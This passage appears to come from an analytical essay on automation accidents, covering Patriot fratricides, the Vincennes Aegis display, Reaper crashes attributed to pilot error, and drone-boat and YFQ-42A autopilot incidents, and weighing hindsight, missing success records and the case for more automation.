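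Warnings given before an accident are also free of hindsight. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence, and an Army investigator later said that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. In 2010, a US government test pilot noticed that the autothrottle of the newer Boeing 787 would not always correct a low speed. The same behaviour surprised the Asiana crew three years later. Such warnings show that somebody could have foreseen the problem, but not that it was the most urgent one at the time, because people tend to forget warnings about accidents that never happen.

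The label "human error" can also end an inquiry too early. UAS Vision's *USAF MQ-9 Crash in Romania Attributed to Pilot Error* describes a pilot who shut down a Reaper's engine and then tried to abort the landing because the display wrongly indicated that the engine was still running. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Doomed Reaper* describes another crash, in which technicians had set up the control station's throttle incorrectly. A pilot who inspected it before the flight did not notice, and a different pilot flew the mission. People made mistakes in both cases, but telling pilots to be more careful would not correct the display or make a bad throttle setting obvious.

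Ding argues that military inquiries tend to avoid system design, because their members are usually operators who do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. His best example is from 1988, when the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. But the display gave only the current altitude, so operators had to compare readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. During development, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued for showing this directly. The 153-page official report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

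Design can also be too easy an explanation, since almost any display looks inadequate after an accident. Ding's evidence is three cases that ended badly and one successful operation, so it cannot show how often similar development methods produced systems that worked safely.

### The successes that accident reports leave out

Suppose a machine makes 100 wrong decisions and operators veto 98 of them. The other two cause accidents, and investigators correctly find that the operator's veto failed in both cases. Someone who read only those two reports would conclude that a veto is useless, because the reports don't include the 98 times it worked.

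Patriot's record has the same problem. The shootdowns are far better known than the nine ballistic missile engagements, of which the Defense Science Board judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the targeted missiles caused damage or casualties. The record also omits near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot came close to hitting friendly aircraft in 1991, but these are not enough to calculate a rate.

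News of successes is no more representative than news of accidents. Altman (2026) mentions in *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight Is* that a drone boat made by Saronic recently rescued a downed F-16 pilot near the Strait of Hormuz. Saronic is also one of the two companies whose boats collided off California. People hear about the rescue and the collision because both were unusual. To compare the risks, the Navy would need to record hours of operation, interventions and near misses for all its boats, including on uneventful trips.

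### Whether more automation would have helped

Some of these losses are arguments for more automation. The Lake Erie boat needed to detect and avoid traffic itself, because no pilot could watch it closely all day. An autothrottle that corrected low airspeed in every mode would probably have saved the Asiana flight. The Reaper that spun after its handover might have survived if its stall protection had stayed active in manual mode. The Air Force's ground-collision avoidance system for fighters already works on this principle.

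Hawley criticizes Patriot but also thinks that a high degree of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Operators who insisted on approving every launch could not keep up, and some missiles would get through, so distrusting the automation would be deadlier than trusting it too much.

But new automation can bring new faults. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, a prototype drone wingman for the Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot had miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company's aircraft president said the new autopilot had made only about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 for the standard one (Trimble, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026). Even 43 flights without a fault would not rule out a failure rate as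 high as about 7%.

Giving Patriot more authority would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had already classified it as a missile. Better automation might have saved it, for example by using narrower criteria or warning the pilots that their transponder had failed. The case for letting a machine act alone is strongest when a mistaken action would do little harm. A research boat loses a few minutes of measurements if it moves away from a harmless motorboat, but firing a missile at a harmless aircraft may kill the crew.
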